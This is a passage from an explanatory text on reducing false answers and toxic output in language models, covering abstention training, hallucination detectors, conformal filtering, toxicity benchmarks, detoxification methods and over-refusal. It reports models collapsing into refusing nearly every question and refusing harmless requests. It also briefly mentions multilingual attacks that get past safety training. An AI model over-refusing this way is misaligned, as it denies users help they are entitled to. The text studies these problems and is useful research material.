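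They confirmed this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 100% to below 1%, though the model still got 94–97% of these questions right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. During such a collapse, the average score rises towards zero, so a developer who watches only the score will think the training is working.

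A common training method also distorts the penalty. It divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's spread. Suppose the model samples 16 responses to a question, and 15 of them are "I don't know". If the remaining response is right, its adjusted score is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If it is wrong, its adjusted score is about −3.9 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9, because the division cancels the penalty's size. A rule meant to require 90% confidence then trains the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

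Search agents can collapse into refusing almost every question even when wrong answers aren't penalized. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining, so abstaining should have been the better choice only when the chance of being right was below 5%. The model ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, probably because refusing is much easier to learn than searching. They then tied the reward for abstaining to how often an earlier version of the model had solved each question, and lowered it whenever the model refused too much. They also started from a model that had already learned from examples how to search. Compared with training that gave no reward for abstaining, right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9% and wrong ones from about 44% to 28%.

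Developers would like to choose how cautious a model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining, but the evidence conflicts on whether this works. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 15.4% to 33.7%, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports direct and effective control. But in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with the same three rewards on nine combinations of model and question set, and in eight of them the share of questions answered changed by less than five percentage points. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on this method to make, for example, a bank's assistant more careful about mortgages than about opening hours.

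Che and colleagues recommend training the model to report its confidence instead of training it to refuse. The model answers every question and adds a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The report earns

$$1-(Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's chance of being right is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives the highest expected score, so honesty pays. By itself, though, this rule would reward a model for getting worse at hard questions. One that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 expects 0.79 points, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 gets a full point. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of more than 1 point for a right answer. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, it answered 98% of questions from the easier group and got 94% of them right. The operator can set the confidence threshold after training and change it at any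 time.

### Detecting false answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues train the model only to answer correctly, not to abstain. They then estimate how likely each answer is to be right and withhold those below a threshold. This method needs a good estimate, and the model's token probabilities are a poor one because they also depend on wording. When asked for Australia's capital, a model can split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which lowers the probability of each wording even though both give the same answer.

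Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced an influential solution, semantic entropy, in 2023. The software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Ten different birthdays in ten attempts give an entropy of 2.30. Nine answers of "Canberra" in various wordings and one of "Sydney" give 0.33, and ten matching answers give 0. Invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, so high entropy suggests that an answer may be invented. But the method requires generating several extra answers per question, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

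A probe avoids the extra answers by reading the model's activations. Researchers collect the activations $h$ for many answers that they have marked as true or false, and fit a weight for each number:

$$\text{probability of being false} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer. For long answers, researchers train probes on individual tokens so that they can show where an answer goes wrong. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used a dataset in which a model with web search had checked the names and other specifics in each text.

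The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored at least 0.997 on the HaluEval-QA benchmark and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. They did better than methods that compare several sampled answers.

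Scores close to 1 are a reason to suspect the benchmark. *PARALLAX* (2026) examines MedHallu, a medical benchmark in which GPT-4 wrote the answers while it could see the correct one. A detector can score well there by recognizing how the texts were worded, which doesn't help with answers that a model writes in normal use. HaluEval's false answers also come from a model asked to make them up, so the TruthfulQA figures are probably a better guide.

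Even those would leave many errors. With an AUROC of about 0.91, a detector might catch 75% of false answers while also flagging 10% of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were false, the product would withhold 75 false answers and 90 true ones. It would show users the other 835, of which 25 would be false, reducing the error rate from 10% to 3%.

Probes also transfer badly. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors did little better than guessing on data unlike their training data, even when the questions had a similar structure. A bank would have to fit a probe on its own customers' questions, using answers its staff have marked, and refit it whenever it changes the model. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, training for accuracy often weakened the model's other signs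 of confidence, but a refitted probe still worked well.

With such a probe, their method had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and the method was slightly worse on average on the other two models. The better argument for the method is therefore that the operator can adjust the threshold without retraining. About 84% of the answers that TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, but semantic entropy did just as well on the untrained model. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more right answers, which may partly explain why abstention training had looked so effective.

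Detecting a false answer doesn't provide the correct one. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations, then tried to remove them by steering the activations, but this had no effect. The steering may have failed because the model didn't contain the right answer.

### Conformal filtering

Nobody knows in advance how much a detector will reduce errors. Conformal methods choose the detector's threshold so that a stated error bound holds. One version, for long answers, removes individual claims until the rest meet the bound.

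The bank's assistant might describe a savings account in four claims, with confidence scores of 0.98, 0.91, 0.72 and 0.40, where only the claim at 0.72 is false. To leave only true claims, a filter has to remove everything scored 0.72 or lower, including the true claim at 0.40. An answer's critical score is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, here 0.72, or 0 if it has no false claims.

The bank proceeds as follows:

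1. Collect $n$ typical answers and have staff mark every claim as true or false.
2. Find each answer's critical score and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable risk $\alpha$, and take the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In every new answer, delete the claims that score at or below the threshold.

With 99 answers and a risk of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the filter keeps the first two claims about the savings account. At least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claim.

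The new answer also has a critical score, but it is unknown. If the answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the filter removes every false claim. This proof holds no matter how the model writes or how good the confidence scores are. With poor confidence scores, however, the filter has to delete nearly everything, and an empty answer counts as a success.

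Deleting claims can also leave an answer that makes no sense, for instance when a later step in a calculation depends on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies the threshold while choosing among complete answers instead of deleting claims afterwards. This method met the chosen level of factuality and produced more useful text than filtering did, especially where claims depended on each other.

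The method depends on exchangeability, meaning that the marked answers and the new one could have come in any order. This assumption fails when customers start asking about a new product, and it can fail when engineers change the system. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set the threshold using 50 claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to other models' answers. It found that the filter was not robust to the difference. Even changing the temperature or storing the model's parameters less precisely can break the assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tried such changes on eight small models and found that tests under the original settings substantially overstated reliability. The bank should therefore mark a new set of answers after every such change.

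Strict bounds also require many marked answers. For a risk of $\alpha$, the procedure needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ of them, or the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list. A risk of 1% requires 99 answers, and a risk of one in 100,000 requires 99,999. With only that many, the threshold is the highest critical score in the set. The bound is also an average over all questions, so it could hold at 90% overall while most answers about mortgages contained a false claim.

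### Verifiers and machine-checked proofs

A verifier is most useful when it can separate correct answers from incorrect ones without relying on the model's confidence or on past answers. Mathematics has the best one in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote the proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean checked.

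Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it, so it rejects a wrong argument however persuasive it is. The model's error rate therefore hardly matters. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the kernel rejects the other 999, and only computing time is lost.

If the kernel has no bugs, a proof it accepts shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. The statement may still not mean what mathematicians intended. For example, any claim about "every whole number that is both even and odd" is provable, because no such number exists. Lean also defines 1/0 as 0, so a formula with division may not mean what a reader expects. People still have to read the statement and its definitions and make sure that the proof adds no axioms, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

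Most factual questions have no such checker because their answers don't follow from axioms. Somebody has to observe who is prime minister today and write it down, and a program can then only compare an answer with that record. If the record is out of date and still names Keir Starmer, the program will accept his name. Many questions, such as whether an account is "suitable for a first-time saver", are also too vague to put in formal terms.

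When no program can check an answer, developers often use a second model to check it. The evidence suggests that good sources help such a checker more than additional reasoning does. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which models judged claims from memory and scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which averages performance over the possible verdicts and has a maximum of 1. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, though inconsistently, and human-selected evidence also helped. A second model trained on the same text as the first, or reading the same outdated page, is likely to approve the first model's mistakes.

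Developers can prevent some factual errors by having ordinary software, not the model, fill in the most important facts. The bank's assistant could write "The fee for this transfer is" followed by the name of an entry in the fee database, and the software would replace that name with the amount. The assistant could no longer invent a fee of €4, but it could still pick the wrong entry, and the database could still be out of date.

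## Defining, measuring and reducing toxic output

A bank's assistant can look up a fee in a database, but it can't look up whether a sentence is abusive, because that depends on the context. Suppose a customer complains that a clerk called her an idiot, and the assistant summarizes the complaint for a manager. An accurate summary has to include the word "idiot", but the assistant would be insulting the customer if it called her that. A filter that searches for insulting words would block both the summary and the insult.

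### Why toxicity has no answer key

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's free online service, Perspective API, gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They object that the same comment can drive some readers away and draw others in. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The people who labeled Jigsaw's training data also followed looser instructions, which let them count a comment as toxic if it was either rude or seemed likely to make people leave.

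People who read the same text often disagree about it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences from a model's training data. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time. As with the model graders discussed earlier, much of that agreement would have happened by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

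$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The students' kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced 72% agreement. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because automatic systems disagreed on them, so the students would probably have agreed more often on ordinary text.

One of the web sentences praises two characters, a drag queen and a young lesbian whom the writer calls a "baby dyke". "Dyke" can be an insult or a name that lesbians use for themselves. Automatic systems flagged the sentence, but the annotators would have kept it. Hartmann and colleagues list similar mistakes by Perspective. It tends to give high scores to African-American English and to counterspeech, in which people describe hatred to oppose it. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

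Almost everyone would call a reply like "Canberra, idiot" abusive, but a developer still has to write down what counts as toxic for a particular product, including who may say what to whom. A bank, for example, could forbid insults to customers but allow quoted insults in complaint summaries. It could then ask several people who resemble its customers to label sample replies, and record how many objected to each one, because a reply that two out of ten people find insulting is a different problem from one that all ten do.

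### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The standard test comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model receives the first half and continues it 25 separate times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective then scores every continuation. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, then

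$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le 25} s_{ij}$$

The second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It resembles pass@25, with a toxic continuation taking the place of a success.

| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
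|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 50% | 87% |

These were base models without post-training. GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested, but no less toxic.

A toxicity probability of 50% means that half of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would correspond to a 2.7% chance per continuation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) generated one continuation per prompt with the smallest GPT-2 and found that 4.2% of those from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. At that rate, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 independent attempts, compared with the 48% that Gehman and colleagues measured. The measured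 figure is probably lower because some prompts are much riskier than others, though some of the gap may arise because the two teams used Perspective years apart.

The expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of texts sampled. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100, so scores from papers that sampled different numbers of texts can't be compared directly.

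To check the classifier, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 continuations. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the continuations, which are what the test is meant to measure. The test also gives the model unfinished sentences to complete, which a bank's assistant rarely receives. The assistant's developers would learn more by testing it on real customer messages, including angry ones.

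### The end of the Perspective API

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no help moving to another tool. Anyone who relies on Perspective for filtering or testing has to replace it this month.

Perspective's scores were hard to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of tests. A language model could therefore have appeared to improve between two papers without changing. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters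 of each text, so an insult at the end of a long reply would not have affected the score.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with the old one, but can no longer score new text the same way. None of the replacements is a clear successor:

- Detoxify is free to download, so its users can keep a fixed version. But it learned from Jigsaw's data, covers 7 languages to Perspective's 18, and, by its own documentation, scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone.
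- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it, which is how Perspective's scores became incomparable.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable language models that read a written policy along with the text. A bank can give them its own definition of abuse, but then has to check that they apply it properly.

A downloadable classifier with a recorded version, tested against the developer's own labeled examples, is probably the best choice for most products.

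### Filtering the training data

The earliest way to reduce toxicity is to remove toxic text before pretraining. A program can score each document for toxicity and drop those above a threshold. But most developers use simple rules that remove only a little text, such as pages from particular web addresses or with explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered out sexually explicit material and personal data. They then trained one copy of the model for ability and another for safety, and taught the final model to imitate both.

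An earlier study by Longpre and others found that filtering abusive text out of a model's training data made the model worse at recognizing abuse. It also lowered the model's scores on most kinds of factual question.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether developers might do better to leave some abuse in the training data and suppress it in the model later. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on the same amount of clean web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic. The table compares the version trained without 4chan posts with the one trained on 10%. Toxicity is the average Perspective score on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, multiplied by 100. Loss measures how badly the model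 predicts ordinary web text.

| Method applied after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak activation steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Strong activation steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

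Before any treatment, the version with 4chan posts was much more toxic than the clean one. After every treatment, it was less toxic. Preference training gave the most useful result for developers. It hardly changed the clean model's toxicity but cut the other's by almost three quarters, at about the same loss. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but made the model much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose to 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{3.23}$, or about 25, up from about 14 before steering. The model was as uncertain about each next token as if it had to choose among 25 equally likely ones.

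Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than separate directions in its activations, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones, and suppressing a rare concept disturbs the others too. In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped less with the rest when the researchers added more examples of it. The corresponding effect in OLMo was small. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the version trained with 25% 4chan posts, though the best probes improved more.

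The finding is a good reason to test whether a filter helps, but a weak reason to add 4chan posts to a large model's training data, because the models were tiny by current standards and the benefit of steering shrank when the share of 4chan posts rose above 10%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training can benefit from low-quality text that developers would normally discard, but it did not study abusive text. Developers who publish their model's weights have another reason for caution, since anyone who downloads the model can switch off the steering and would then have a more abusive model than one trained on filtered data.

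### Preference training

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in the table above, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one polite ($y_w$) and one abusive ($y_l$). Training minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer, $\pi$ is the trained model's, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. The expression falls whenever the polite answer becomes more likely relative to the abusive one. Unlike RLHF, this needs no separate model to predict people's preferences.

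Ordinary post-training already reduces toxicity a good deal. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base models with their released chat versions. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 20% to 3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22% to 5% for Mistral 7B. On toxic prompts it remained high, falling from 99% to 63% for Llama and from 99.5% to 79% for Mistral. The paper defines toxicity probability as an average score, but the figures are probably shares of prompts, because several exceed the same model's expected maximum, which an average cannot do.

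Released chat models can still do badly on harder toxicity tests. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026), four small chat models gave toxic responses to between 34% and 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities. Most of these statements express prejudice without slurs. The researchers had each model list words that often appeared in its own toxic text. Whenever the model wrote one of those words, it checked the sentence and rewrote it if necessary. The researchers then used the original and rewritten sentences as pairs for DPO, without human labels.

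| Chat model | Toxic responses before | After | Highest score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% | 97% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 21.5% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 8.0% | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 13.7% | 97% | 90% |

The training made toxic responses much rarer but hardly changed how toxic the worst one was, which is roughly what one would expect from LeCun's March 2023 thread. The perplexity of the responses more than doubled for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 but fell slightly for Llama 3.2. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall.

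A model may also still be able to write abuse after preference training. A 2024 study of GPT-2 by Andrew Lee and others found that DPO taught the model to bypass the parameters that produce toxic text, without removing them. Later training can bring the behavior back, even unintentionally, and narrow training on an unrelated task can cause much broader misconduct, as the next section explains.

### Changing the probabilities during writing

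Other methods leave the model unchanged and intervene during text generation. The simplest assigns zero probability to every word on a list of slurs and swearwords. When Gehman and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 43%, because text can be abusive without containing any of the listed words. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text instead reduced it to 23%.

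PPLM, the early form of activation steering, did better still, at 17%. But it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt. With 25, its figure could have been as high as 37%.

DExperts gets its signal from two more language models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. The new probability of each token is proportional to

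$$P_{\text{base}} \times \left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}}{P_{\text{anti}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the base model gives "idiot" a probability of 2%, the expert 1% and the anti-expert 8%. With α = 1.5, the software multiplies the 2% by $(1/8)^{1.5}$, or 0.044. If the expert and anti-expert agree on all other tokens, the final probability of "idiot" is about 0.09%.

Surana and colleagues used this setting with the smallest GPT-2. None of its continuations of ordinary prompts scored as toxic, compared with 1.5% for ToxiGen prompts. Each continuation took about ten times as long to generate as before. The 1.5% is probably too low, because Perspective often misses prejudice that contains no slurs.

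DExperts did far worse in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), which used a larger GPT-2 and the 1,199 most difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations each. Perplexity here is computed by running a larger model on the output, so a higher number usually means less natural text.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
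|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| DeStein, which steers activations | 6.2% | 8.7 |
| RAD, guided by a reward model (strongest setting) | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| TIDE, their own method | 0.3% | 5.5 |

The two studies of DExperts use different prompts and temperatures. Saglam and Kalogerias set the temperature to 0.1, which concentrates nearly all the probability on the top token. At that setting, a method that shifts probabilities slightly seldom changes which token the model picks. Operators often use low temperatures for customer service, so they should test such a method at the temperature they plan to use.

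TIDE changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. It tries small random changes, measures which of them lower the continuation's Perspective score, moves the embeddings in that direction and repeats. The prompt still reads the same to a person. Because TIDE continues until the score drops below 0.5, and Perspective was also used for grading, a result near zero is almost guaranteed. Better evidence is that TIDE still beat the alternatives at similar perplexity when Detoxify was used instead. It takes up to nine seconds per continuation, compared with about one for RAD.

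### Removing toxicity from the activations

Activation steering adds a direction to a model's activations, and detoxification methods more often take one away. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, looked at the part of each layer known as the feed-forward network. Its output is a sum of fixed vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by a number $m_i$ that depends on the text:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

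Earlier researchers had found vectors that make swearwords more likely. Duan and colleagues deleted the 500 most toxic ones, but toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining vectors can still combine to produce the same text, because a vector that normally favors harmless words can favor swearwords when its multiplier is negative.

GLOSS removes a set of directions instead of individual vectors. It runs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and finds the directions in which the activations differ most. It keeps the directions most closely associated with a list of bad words, then changes the parameters so that the feed-forward networks' outputs have no component along them. In two dimensions, if toxicity were the horizontal direction, an output of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

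On the Qwen3-8B base model, this method lowered the average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.45 to 0.25, while DPO lowered it only to 0.39. Perplexity rose from 10.6 to 11.4. Removing random directions instead left toxicity almost unchanged, so the directions the method selected were specific to toxic text. But because it uses bad words to select them, it may work less well on prejudice expressed in polite language.

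Singh, Xu and colleagues (*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, 2026) make a similar change to the activations while the model generates text, so an operator can adjust the change's strength or turn it off. The change reduced toxicity by 38% in the base model Mistral-7B and by 34% in a version with some post-training.

Most results for these methods come from base models with at most 14 billion parameters, tested on prompts that researchers chose because they provoke abuse. The experiments on small chat models are closer to real products, but their prompts were also meant to be difficult. These studies are useful for comparing methods, but they can't show how often a leading commercial assistant insults an ordinary customer. That rate is likely to be far lower than the rates in these tests.

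### Classifiers on the input and output

The last place to intervene is outside the model. A classifier checks the user's message, the reply or both, and the product blocks what the classifier flags. This works with any model, including closed ones, and doesn't affect the text that passes.

The model can even act as its own classifier. Duan and colleagues tested Self-Examination, in which a model reviews its own output. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.45 to 0.24, slightly better than GLOSS, without raising perplexity. Results from Zhang, Jiang and Zou suggest that this helps because a model can recognize much of the abuse it fails to avoid writing. Llama 3.1 8B's chat version recognized toxic ToxiGen statements almost perfectly and wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the harmless ones, but 39.5% of its own responses to prompts from the same dataset were toxic. The check requires a second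 pass through the model, and the product has to wait for the result before replying.

Products more often use separate guard models. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of them, each with 8 billion parameters, on more than 300,000 sentences from the web. MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 had kappas of only 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two. The models tend to flag different kinds of content. Among sentences that simpler filters had passed, 69% of Llama Guard's warnings concerned privacy or intellectual property, while 75% of MD-Judge's fell under representation and toxicity. A bank that only wants to block abuse should therefore use the category that a guard model reports, not its overall safe-or-unsafe verdict.

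The two students would have kept 91% of the sentences that guard models flagged. The share of false alarms in a product could differ, because the sample contained many disputed cases and the students were asked about training data. Guard models are also meant for conversations, not isolated sentences from web pages.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes attacks that get past safety training by using a less common language, mixing languages or changing the script. A common defense is to translate everything into English first, but the translation can lose an insult or introduce one. A product that serves customers in several languages needs a separate test for each.

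### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of messages are toxic. The filter catches 95% of those, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes 99% of the rest, which is its specificity. Out of a million messages:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
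| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if a share $r$ of messages is toxic, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times r}{\text{sensitivity}\times r + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-r)}$$

Catching every toxic message would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 8.7% to only 9.1%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would bring it to 49%, because nearly all the errors come from the huge number of harmless messages. The share of messages that are toxic matters just as much. If it were 10%, as it might be in a test set, 91% of the original filter's alarms would be correct. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though only about 9% of the alarms would be correct when a customer used the filter.

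Perspective scores can overstate the probability that a text is toxic when toxic texts are rare. Gehman and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw calibrated them on data that was half toxic. On such data, toxic texts outnumber harmless ones nine to one among texts that score 0.9. If only one text in a thousand is toxic, and the classifier otherwise behaves the same, the ratio becomes 9 to 999, so a text with this score has a less than 1% chance of being toxic.

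Whether a 9% hit rate is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it makes the assistant write a new reply, a false alarm delays the reply by a second or two, and the filter cuts toxic replies from 1,000 to about 50 per million. If an alarm closes the customer's account, the bank wrongly punishes about ten customers for every one it catches. If staff review each alarm for 30 seconds, a million messages create about 91 hours of work.

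A second filter can help by checking only what the first one flags. If it has the same accuracy and its errors are independent, about 900 of the remaining 1,000 alarms will be correct. But two filters that both react to swearing, or to any mention of gay people, will make many of the same mistakes, so the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

### Harm to minorities and their dialects

False alarms affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests of its toxicity classifier, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, apparently because abusive comments often mention gay people. When developers use such a classifier to filter training data, the language model trains on less text by and about those groups.

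Two 2021 studies, one led by Albert Xu and the other by Johannes Welbl at DeepMind, found that detoxification made models worse at handling text about minorities or in dialects such as African-American English. The standard test could not reveal this damage because it scored the models' output with Perspective, which researchers had also used to help choose the training text. Both studies used models that are now old and had little or no post-training.

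Later work shows that classifiers still have this bias. Stranisci and colleagues compared sentences that mention transgender people with those that mention cisgender (non-transgender) people. The table covers only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, so all the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text.

| System | Flagged, cisgender | Flagged, transgender |
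|---|---|---|
| Word list of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The comparison doesn't control for the sentences' topics, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of pages that mention transgender people. If more of those pages are pornographic, a list of sexual terms should flag them more often. But guard models from three organizations showed the same pattern, and the students would have kept most of what those models flagged.

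Dan and colleagues still list the suppression of dialect and of speech about identity as an unsolved problem. It is unclear how much this problem affects the largest current models, which learn from far more text and get much more post-training. Developers can check their own products by writing the same requests in standard English and in a dialect, or with and without a mention of the customer's identity, and comparing how often the system blocks or refuses each version.

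### Refusing harmless requests

A model can avoid toxic output by refusing to answer, just as it can avoid false statements by always saying "I don't know". Refusing harmless requests, called over-refusal, often happens because the model or its filter reacts to a single word instead of the meaning of the request. Surana and colleagues note that a rule that blocks "kill" also blocks a question about killing cancer cells.

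XSTest, a test suite published in 2024, measures how often a model refuses safe requests. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. Both sets are necessary because a model could get a perfect score on either one alone by always answering or always refusing. A developer should therefore report both the share of safe requests that the model refuses and the share of unsafe ones that it answers. A bank could add cases from its own work, such as a customer who has to quote a racist message to report it.

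Some requests deserve neither a full answer nor a refusal. Suppose a teacher asks for a 1930s propaganda speech against a minority to use in class. A model could explain the typical claims and techniques, and quote a short historical example with its context, without writing a new speech that somebody could post online. OpenAI introduced training for such answers with GPT-5 in August 2025 under the name "safe completions". The training scores an answer for both safety and helpfulness and multiplies the two scores. The numbers here are illustrative:

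| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the speech | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses without explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explains the techniques and quotes an example | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

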